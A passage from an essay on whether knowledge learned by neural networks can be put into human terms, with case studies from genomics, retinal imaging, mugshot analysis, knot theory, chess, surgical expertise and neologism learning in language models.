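Researchers had drawn biological findings from smaller networks years earlier. In *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict where four transcription factors attach to DNA in mouse stem cells. Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off, and each recognises short DNA patterns called motifs. BPNet predicts a binding signal for every letter of DNA from the sequence alone.

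The researchers calculated how much each input letter contributed to a prediction and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs. They also gave BPNet invented sequences with two motifs at different distances. They found that the protein Nanog tended to bind motifs spaced at multiples of about ten and a half letters. That is one full turn of the DNA helix, so the binding sites fall on the same side of the molecule. Biologists already knew about the helix and motifs, but they didn't expect Nanog to favor this spacing.

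BPNet also predicted that some proteins help others bind but that the effect can be one-sided. For instance, a motif for the protein Sox2 should strengthen Nanog's binding nearby, while a Nanog motif should have little effect on Sox2's binding. The team edited individual DNA letters in living cells and measured binding again, and the results agreed with the predictions. Such edits can disable a motif but can't move it, so they test cooperation more directly than spacing. Inserting about five letters between two Nanog motifs would test spacing directly, because it would turn one motif to the opposite side of the helix.

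The same laboratory has since developed a finer method of inspection, called PISA. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, give each input letter $i$ a separate score, $\mathbb{P}_{i\to j}$, for its effect on the prediction at each position $j$. The scores approximate Shapley values, which average the change a letter makes over all the orders in which one could reveal the letters to the network. For each position they add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline:

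$$\sum_i \mathbb{P}_{i\to j}=y_j-y_j^{\text{baseline}}$$

Older methods give each DNA letter one score for the whole region, which can hide an effect. If a letter raises the signal by 1 at two positions and lowers it by 2 between them, its score is zero. McAnany and colleagues found this pattern at repeats of the letters CA in fruit-fly DNA, which make a narrow dip in the DNA's accessibility with a raised shoulder on each side. When they replaced 712 of these repeats in simulation, the dip flattened but the total signal hardly changed. Earlier studies had already linked the repeat to gene activity.

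PISA can also separate some laboratory artefacts from biology, which the Alzheimer's study could not do. To map nucleosomes in yeast, researchers use an enzyme that cuts DNA more often at certain letters, so a network trained on the results learns this bias along with the nucleosomes' positions. McAnany and colleagues reasoned that a letter that helps position a nucleosome should affect both ends of its DNA fragment equally, while a letter that only attracts the enzyme should affect just the nearby end. If a letter scores 5 at the near end and 2 at the far end, then 2 is biology and 3 is bias. They used these differences to train a second network on the bias alone, then trained a corrected model of the nucleosomes.

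The motifs found in the corrected model were mostly ones that biologists already associated with nucleosomes. A less expected result came from simulating the insertion of a strong motif at every position in the yeast genome, which revealed 4,498 barriers that blocked the motif's influence. More than half of them lay within 100 letters of a boundary in the genome's folding that a separate laboratory technique had found. Many of the barriers consist of several runs of the letter A, but nobody knows how these runs block the influence.

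To test the model in living yeast, the team used a search algorithm to find three single-letter DNA changes that the model predicted would shift a nucleosome away from a particular binding site. Two of the changes created a known motif. When the researchers edited the yeast, the nucleosome moved as predicted. They tested two more designs, one of which worked. The model can therefore help design DNA, but its predictions are sometimes wrong. The first design relied on a known motif, so its success doesn't test the role of the A runs.

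McAnany and colleagues caution that PISA shows which sequence rules a network has learned, but not which proteins and mechanisms produce those rules in a cell. Once biologists have confirmed a rule by editing DNA, the evidence for it no longer depends on the network.

### What doctors learned from photographs of the eye

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on retinal photographs and found that it could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists could not do this and did not know what in the photographs the network could be using.

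In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out how a neural network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They trained their own network to do this, studied images that highlight the areas behind its answers, and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine appeared in an independent set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in another set. Men's eyes had a longer network of blood vessels, with more branches and branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

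If all nine differences had been due to chance, a second test at the usual 5 percent threshold would have confirmed fewer than one on average, so five confirmations are good evidence that at least some are real. But the five aren't separate discoveries, because a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and branching points.

The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's, but they improved markedly afterwards. This goes further than the grandmaster study because the researchers could put the features into words and had confirmed them on new data before teaching them. A comparison group that practised on labelled photographs without hearing about the features would show how much the descriptions contributed.

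The five differences between male and female eyes are real whether or not the network uses them. Nobody has shown that they account for its accuracy, and it may rely mostly on something else. The work has little practical value because doctors already know their patients' sex, but having that information made the answers easy to check.

### Naming what a network sees in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the variation in judges' decisions that an algorithm could predict from the available data.

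To find out which features of the photographs mattered, the researchers used a second network that generates realistic faces. They altered a face step by step in the direction that most changed the predicted chance of jail, and showed people the faces from either end. The viewers described the difference in their own words, and many said that one face looked better groomed. Other people then rated real mugshots for grooming. Well-groomed defendants were less likely to go to jail, and demographic differences did not explain this. The researchers repeated the procedure to look for a feature other than grooming, and found that defendants with fuller faces were also less likely to go to jail.

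This method uses the network to find a direction of change, without examining individual activations. People then describe the change, and their descriptions must predict decisions about real defendants. Anyone can now rate photographs for grooming without the network. But it's impossible to tell from court records whether judges respond to grooming itself or to something that accompanies it, such as having a stable home.

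### From attribution scores to a theorem about knots

In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a finding is true. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for a link between two ways of describing a knot, which in mathematics is a closed loop in space. One includes a whole number called the signature, $\sigma$, and the other uses the geometry of the space around the knot, including its volume.

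They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities, and it was right about 78 percent of the time. This suggested that a link existed. To see which quantities mattered, they calculated an attribution score for each one:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L_n$ is the network's error on knot $n$, so $r_i$ measures how sensitive the error is to input $x_i$. Three inputs stood out. They describe two translations, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, that measure the shape of the boundary of a tube around the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

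$$\text{slope}=\mathrm{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

where Re takes the real part of a complex number. With the made-up values $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=1+2i$, the ratio is $4-8i$ and the slope is 4. The slope is roughly twice the signature, so one would expect a signature of about 2.

The team first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could grow no faster than the volume:

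$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|<c_1\,\text{vol}+c_2$$

Several large collections of knots supported this, but the researchers then constructed knots that violated it. They corrected the statement and proved that

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|\le c\,\frac{\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}$$

where $c$ is a constant and inj, the injectivity radius, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Halving it makes the bound eight times looser, which allows for the exceptions. The network had suggested which quantities to study, but people had to invent the slope, find the counterexamples and write the proof.

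The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a 2021 review that deep learning played only a small part in this result and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Later work partly supports him. In *KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues predicted the signature with 81.6 percent accuracy using a network with only about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300,000 in the original. A simpler method might therefore have found the same three inputs. This matters for judging interpretability as a tool, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

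### Familiar quantities in unexpected places

Most of these discoveries give a familiar quantity a new role.

| Subject | Familiar ingredient | What was unexpected | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Length of DNA fragments | Its weight compared with methylation | 25 people from a separate group |
| Nanog binding | Motifs and the DNA helix | Preference for spacing by full turns | DNA edits, mainly of cooperation between motifs |
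| Sex differences in the retina | Vessels and brightness | Differences between men and women | Two further sets of photographs |
| Judges' decisions | Grooming and facial fullness | Their link with jail | Ratings of real mugshots |
| Knots | Geometric measurements | A combination that tracks the signature | Proof |

The natural slope comes closest to a new concept, because mathematicians named and defined it, but it is a new combination of known quantities. The dark-matter formula also combined known quantities, and the protein features that exposed gaps in a database applied existing labels to more proteins.

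These methods favour discoveries that can be described in existing terms. In the knot study, every input already had a name, so attribution scores could only pick out named quantities. Goodfire's team converted its nine features into standard measures of length before testing them, which would have discarded anything those measures don't capture. Ludwig and Mullainathan relied on viewers to put the difference they saw into words. Any of these networks might have contained a wholly new idea that the methods missed.

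A finding is also much easier to check when it involves familiar concepts. An ophthalmologist can measure vessels, and a mathematician can calculate the slope of a knot that the network never saw. Learning that a known quantity matters more than expected can be as useful as a new concept to a scientist choosing the next experiment.

### Searches that found nothing

Researchers seldom publish when they look inside a model and find nothing of interest, so published discoveries can make the method look more productive than it is. Suppose 100 teams each test one idea from a model, and ten of the ideas are true. If the tests detect 80 percent of true ideas and wrongly confirm 5 percent of false ones, the teams will announce eight real discoveries and four or five false ones. If small samples reduce the detection rate to 50 percent, nearly half of the announced discoveries will be false.

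Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a classifier's true AUROC is 0.65 and many teams test it on 25 people each. In about three tests out of ten, the score will by luck be high enough that the whole interval lies above 0.5. The average score in those tests will be about 0.78, the same as the figure for fragment length. A reader who sees only the successful test can't tell whether the Alzheimer's result is inflated in this way.

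Some of the studies report their failures. Delavari and colleagues reported all 14 of their hypotheses, including the nine that failed at one of the two stages, and McAnany and colleagues reported the yeast design that did not work. These reports don't cover whole projects that nobody wrote up. Teams could make more failures visible by registering the model, the hypothesis and the test before they see the results. The larger validation of fragment length will be informative only if the companies publish it whatever the result.

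## Arguments about whether a network's expertise can be put into human terms

Most of the reported discoveries were new roles for familiar quantities. The networks may have learned little else, or researchers may be failing to recognise other concepts they have learned. The results so far fit both explanations, so optimists and pessimists also rely on more general arguments about networks, the world and human understanding.

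### Do good predictors end up with the same concepts?

One argument for optimism is that the world contains a limited number of useful regularities, which both networks and people have to find to predict well. If a network and people both predict the same thing well, they should have found many of the same regularities, and people should already have names for most of what the network has learned. As some evidence for this, AlphaZero learned roughly the same piece values that beginners are taught, although it trained without human games.

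Hewitt and colleagues describe the argument that scale will close the gap between human and machine concepts. Language models that could once barely write a coherent paragraph now write poetry and code, so the overlap in concepts has grown, and larger models should extend it. They reply that the overlap grows only while machines are catching up with people. After that, they argue, the gap widens, because a machine that outperforms people must be doing something people don't know how to do.

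A program can outplay people without any new concepts, by calculating further or by weighting familiar ideas better. If different learners converge on the same regularities, a network's knowledge probably concerns things people can recognise, but it may not come in pieces people can use. Two learners can find the same regularity and describe it differently. Transformers, for example, have represented orbits as ellipses or as forces, depending on how much of the past they saw. A person can also think about only a few things at once, while one layer of AlphaZero holds 16,384 numbers.

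Optimists can also point out that researchers can read every weight in a network, copy the whole network and repeat an experiment on it a million times, so nothing about its expertise should stay hidden forever. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a complete map of a system doesn't explain it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough to understand how that system works. This is a good argument against relying on the weights alone, but Hewitt and colleagues underrate experiments. Unlimited experiments make it easy to test a proposed explanation, although someone still has to propose it.

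### Can a true description be too long to use?

Pessimists argue that a skill may consist of thousands of small adjustments, each applying only in certain contexts. A faithful description would have to list them all, which would make it too long for anyone to learn the skill from it.

AlphaZero plays well in positions it has never seen, so its knowledge must have some structure that carries over from one position to another. That rules out the extreme version of this argument, in which every combination of facts about a position needs its own unrelated adjustment. Forty yes-or-no facts can occur in about a trillion combinations, and AlphaZero saw far fewer positions than that in training, so it could not have learned a separate adjustment for each.

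However, a structure that is compact for a network can still be too long for a person. Suppose a network evaluates positions with

$$v=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,c_i c_j$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $w_{ij}$ is the adjustment when concepts $i$ and $j$ occur together. With 200 concepts there are 19,900 adjustments. A network can easily store that many. Every concept could have a familiar name, and the formula fits on one line, but no player could remember all the weights and add up the relevant ones during a game.

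A shorter version may still be useful if a few adjustments matter much more than the rest. Suppose the adjustments contribute independently to the variation in $v$, and the $k$th largest contributes in proportion to $1/k^2$. The ten largest, which a player could learn, then account for 94 percent of the variation. If all 19,900 contribute equally, any ten account for only 0.05 percent. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on how unequal the contributions are. Researchers can measure this, and it may differ between concepts in the same network. GraphCast, for example, spread information about a cyclone's intensity over far more features than information about its position.

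### Would people recognise an unfamiliar idea?

Even a short description helps only if someone finds it. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers tend to find the human-like concepts they want to see in networks, so they may miss an unfamiliar idea or give it a familiar name that doesn't fit.

Selection also affects the evidence for optimism. Schut and colleagues conclude in their preprint that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But they taught only champion grandmasters, and only concepts that a weaker network had already learned. A concept that nobody could learn from examples would probably never have reached the grandmasters.

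The best reply to pessimists is that a network's ideas don't have to be familiar for people to learn them. Eye specialists did not know how a network could tell men's retinas from women's, but they learned to do it themselves after researchers studied the network's answers. Testing an idea on new cases works equally well whether the idea is strange or familiar, but thinking of an idea to test is the hard part.

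### Patterns that predict but that people can't see

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises the possibility that networks succeed by using real patterns that people cannot grasp. Buckner starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

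Buckner relies on a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the patterns behind such errors help to predict what real images contain. Researchers had first assumed that the errors came from noise, meaning accidental quirks of the training images. In the study, networks trained only on adversarial images still classified new, ordinary images well. Networks trained on images with the patterns removed were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

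Buckner then supposes, for the sake of argument, that some sciences depend on patterns like these. AlphaFold, for instance, might use patterns spread across a protein's whole chain of amino acids. Biologists could then predict how proteins fold without the sense of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to an explanation.

Buckner doesn't conclude that scientists should trust such patterns, because a pattern that isn't noise can still be an artefact, produced by the instrument rather than a property of the thing they are studying. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is, but it isn't part of the scene. When Buckner worked in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted that forest perfectly, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. It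 would be equally wrong to dismiss every pattern that people can't see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people.

To separate artefacts from real patterns, Buckner suggests working out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and intervening on the pattern to see whether anything in the world changes. Agreement between methods is the weakest of these tests when the artefact is in the data. If a clinic stored patients' blood differently from healthy people's, every network trained on those samples could find the same false signal. Intervention is a much stronger test. For example, editing the DNA letters that BPNet had identified changed where proteins attached.

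People may also be able to perceive more of these patterns than the panda example suggests. Buckner cites a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images, many apparently meaningless, and guessed which label a computer had given them. They did better than chance on most of the images. A pattern that people can't see may also have a short description. Nobody can see the length of a DNA fragment, but a laboratory can measure it once someone knows to look. A pattern is beyond human understanding only if its description is also too long to use, so Buckner's worry partly depends on the argument about length.

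### New words for new concepts

People have always coined words for regularities they needed to discuss. Chess players, for example, say "fork" and "pin" to avoid long descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for concepts that people and machines don't share. They concede that a long description in existing words might express any concept, but they compare this with having to describe a house every time one mentions it. A word can also be combined with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

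The strongest objection to naming a network's concepts is that a name is useful only to people who can tell when it applies. Whoever coined the chess term "pin", for example, could point to one on the board. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word. Each of the 2,100 training examples contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for, and a response of that kind, such as a single sentence. They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To check its description, they put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the responses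 changed in the same way.

The results show how much of the difference between Gemma's normal responses and the training examples each version reproduced. A figure above 100 means the version went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
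| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could usually describe a habit it had learned only from examples, but it described its overuse of "like" badly, as a person might, even though it had fully acquired the habit.

Some descriptions also worked for the model without making sense to people. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would not read "lack" as a request for a short answer, so people and models can successfully use the same word with different meanings.

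These seven concepts were all human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. The earlier proposal by Hewitt and colleagues includes a small experiment that starts from the model's ratings instead, using a new word for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma gave responses that averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own scale, compared with 3.2 for the opposite request. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely bad in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the responses it rated lowest. A reader can learn something about Gemma from the new word, but only by studying examples and working out what they have in common.

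Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should help explain what they have learned. They imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that finds out what a player already understands, introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's level and answers questions. They accept that a conversation may miss important parts of what a model does, and that such a tutor would be hard to evaluate because each pupil's replies change the lesson. AlphaZero itself produces no language, so someone would also have to check that the tutor's explanations, however fluent, matched the chess network's computations.

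### Know-how in practitioners' heads

People had trouble putting expertise into words long before neural networks existed. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for abilities people have but can't explain, such as riding a bicycle. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that this term covers three different things.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the listener needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance, and science could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a society, and Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends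 on what other people accept.

Collins also criticises Polanyi's claim that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable as needlessly mysterious. He prefers to say that a text means nothing until someone interprets it. The same is true of a formula from a network, since a reader needs some background to know what its symbols stand for and when to apply it.

Collins doesn't think machines have knowledge, because they don't share people's social life, but his categories still help to sort the obstacles. Fragment length in the Alzheimer's study was closest to the relational kind, because anyone could have measured it once the question came up. The 19,900 adjustments are more like balancing on a bicycle. Someone could write them all down, but reading the list wouldn't make anyone a strong player, just as the equations of balance wouldn't teach a child to ride. The collective kind matters when people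 name what a network has found, because a term like "well-groomed" means something only to people who share a standard of grooming.

### What experts leave out

Studies of surgeons show how much practitioners omit even when they try to explain everything. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. All three were reputed to be outstanding teachers and were told to think aloud as thoroughly as possible. An interviewer then went through the films with them and asked about each decision, a method called cognitive task analysis. The team used the interviews to make a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decisions. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46 to 61 percent of the steps but explained how to perform only 26 to 50 percent. They had described 25 to 43 percent of the decisions.

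Other procedures gave similar results. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found that surgeons who described an emergency artery repair without help omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts who taught how to open a patient's airway through the neck left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. Even with structured questions, they described only 66 percent of all steps, up from 44 percent.

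Recovering this knowledge takes 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise, according to Sullivan and colleagues, but the effort seems worthwhile. Clark reports in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* that people learn an average of 45 percent more from teaching based on well-tested versions of the method than from teaching based on current ways of analysing tasks.

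Most of these samples are tiny. The checklists came largely from interviews with experts, so they contain mainly knowledge that some expert could put into words when questioned well. The studies therefore can't show how much surgeons know that none of them could describe.

Researchers can study experts' decisions instead of their explanations. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) compares two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 diseases. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' accounts of how they diagnose the diseases, and a computer program derived the other from a few hundred of pathologists' diagnoses. On 340 cases, the rules based on the accounts ranked the right disease first 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.6 percent for the program's rules. People could read both sets, so the program's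 rules contained something that could be put into words but that the pathologists' accounts left out.

The size of that gap is uncertain. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had examined a public version of the data. One of the experts' rules required below-normal rainfall for a root disease, but rainfall was above normal in all ten cases of it. The experts may have been wrong, or someone may have recorded the condition backwards. Edwards also could not reproduce the published results with that version.

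A readable, accurate rule can also miss the concept. The program's rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, and the second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. A pathologist would not teach the disease this way, though the rule may be enough to tell it from the 16 others in the study.

### Questioning a surgeon and measuring a network

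An interviewer can ask a surgeon why she changed instruments, and she can demonstrate the movement or correct a misunderstanding. Because they share a language and much of their experience, a few good questions can bring out much of what she knows. But she can't repeat an operation ten thousand times with one detail changed, and nobody can check her account against a complete record of her brain activity.

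Researchers can do both with a network, but they lack the background they would share with a human expert. Nothing in AlphaZero's training favoured categories that a chess player would recognise, so an interviewer's usual questions have no obvious counterpart. The soybean method needs no shared background because it uses only decisions, and a network can produce as many of those as researchers want. BinProp does something similar with Stockfish's evaluations. But the purple-seed rule shows why more decisions are not enough, since someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether a rule expresses an idea or only happens to fit.

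### A sacrifice that is hard to put into a rule

A positional sacrifice is a good test for both sides of the argument. A chess player might give up a rook, worth 5 points on the beginner's scale, for a knight worth 3, because their remaining pieces will be stronger for the rest of the game. A grandmaster can point to those pieces but can't say exactly how much stronger they must be to make up for the 2 points. AlphaZero's evaluation of the position is a single number that comes without an explanation.

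AlphaZero will give up material for a better position, but Hewitt and colleagues consider such statements too general to be of much use. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, are much more specific. They describe each position with seven measures, including material, mobility, space and control of the centre. They define a positional sacrifice as a movement into a region of these measures where material falls while central control and the coordination of the pieces are high. A computer can check whether a sequence of moves fits this definition, but Banaee and Lowry set the boundaries by hand and illustrate the concept with one annotated game. Their definition also identifies an attempted positional sacrifice without showing whether it is good, since a bad one could follow the same path.

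To find out whether the judgement can be stated as a usable rule, researchers could collect several hundred such sacrifices and make small changes to each position, such as moving a pawn or removing a defender. A network like Leela could evaluate every version. Grandmasters could judge a sample and suggest which changes ought to matter, which would shorten the search. The researchers would then fit rules of increasing length to the network's evaluations and test them on new positions.

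The optimists would be right about this concept if five or ten conditions predicted most of the evaluations, and players who learned those conditions judged new sacrifices better. The pessimists would be right if accuracy kept rising slowly over hundreds of conditions, and players would then do better to study examples. The grandmasters' answers would show whether they were using a short rule they had never stated or had the same difficulty as the people interpreting the network.

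Some conditions probably can't be put into any short rule. For example, a player can learn only by calculating that AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depends on whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7. A short rule would have many exceptions like this, but a player could still use it to decide which sacrifices are worth calculating.
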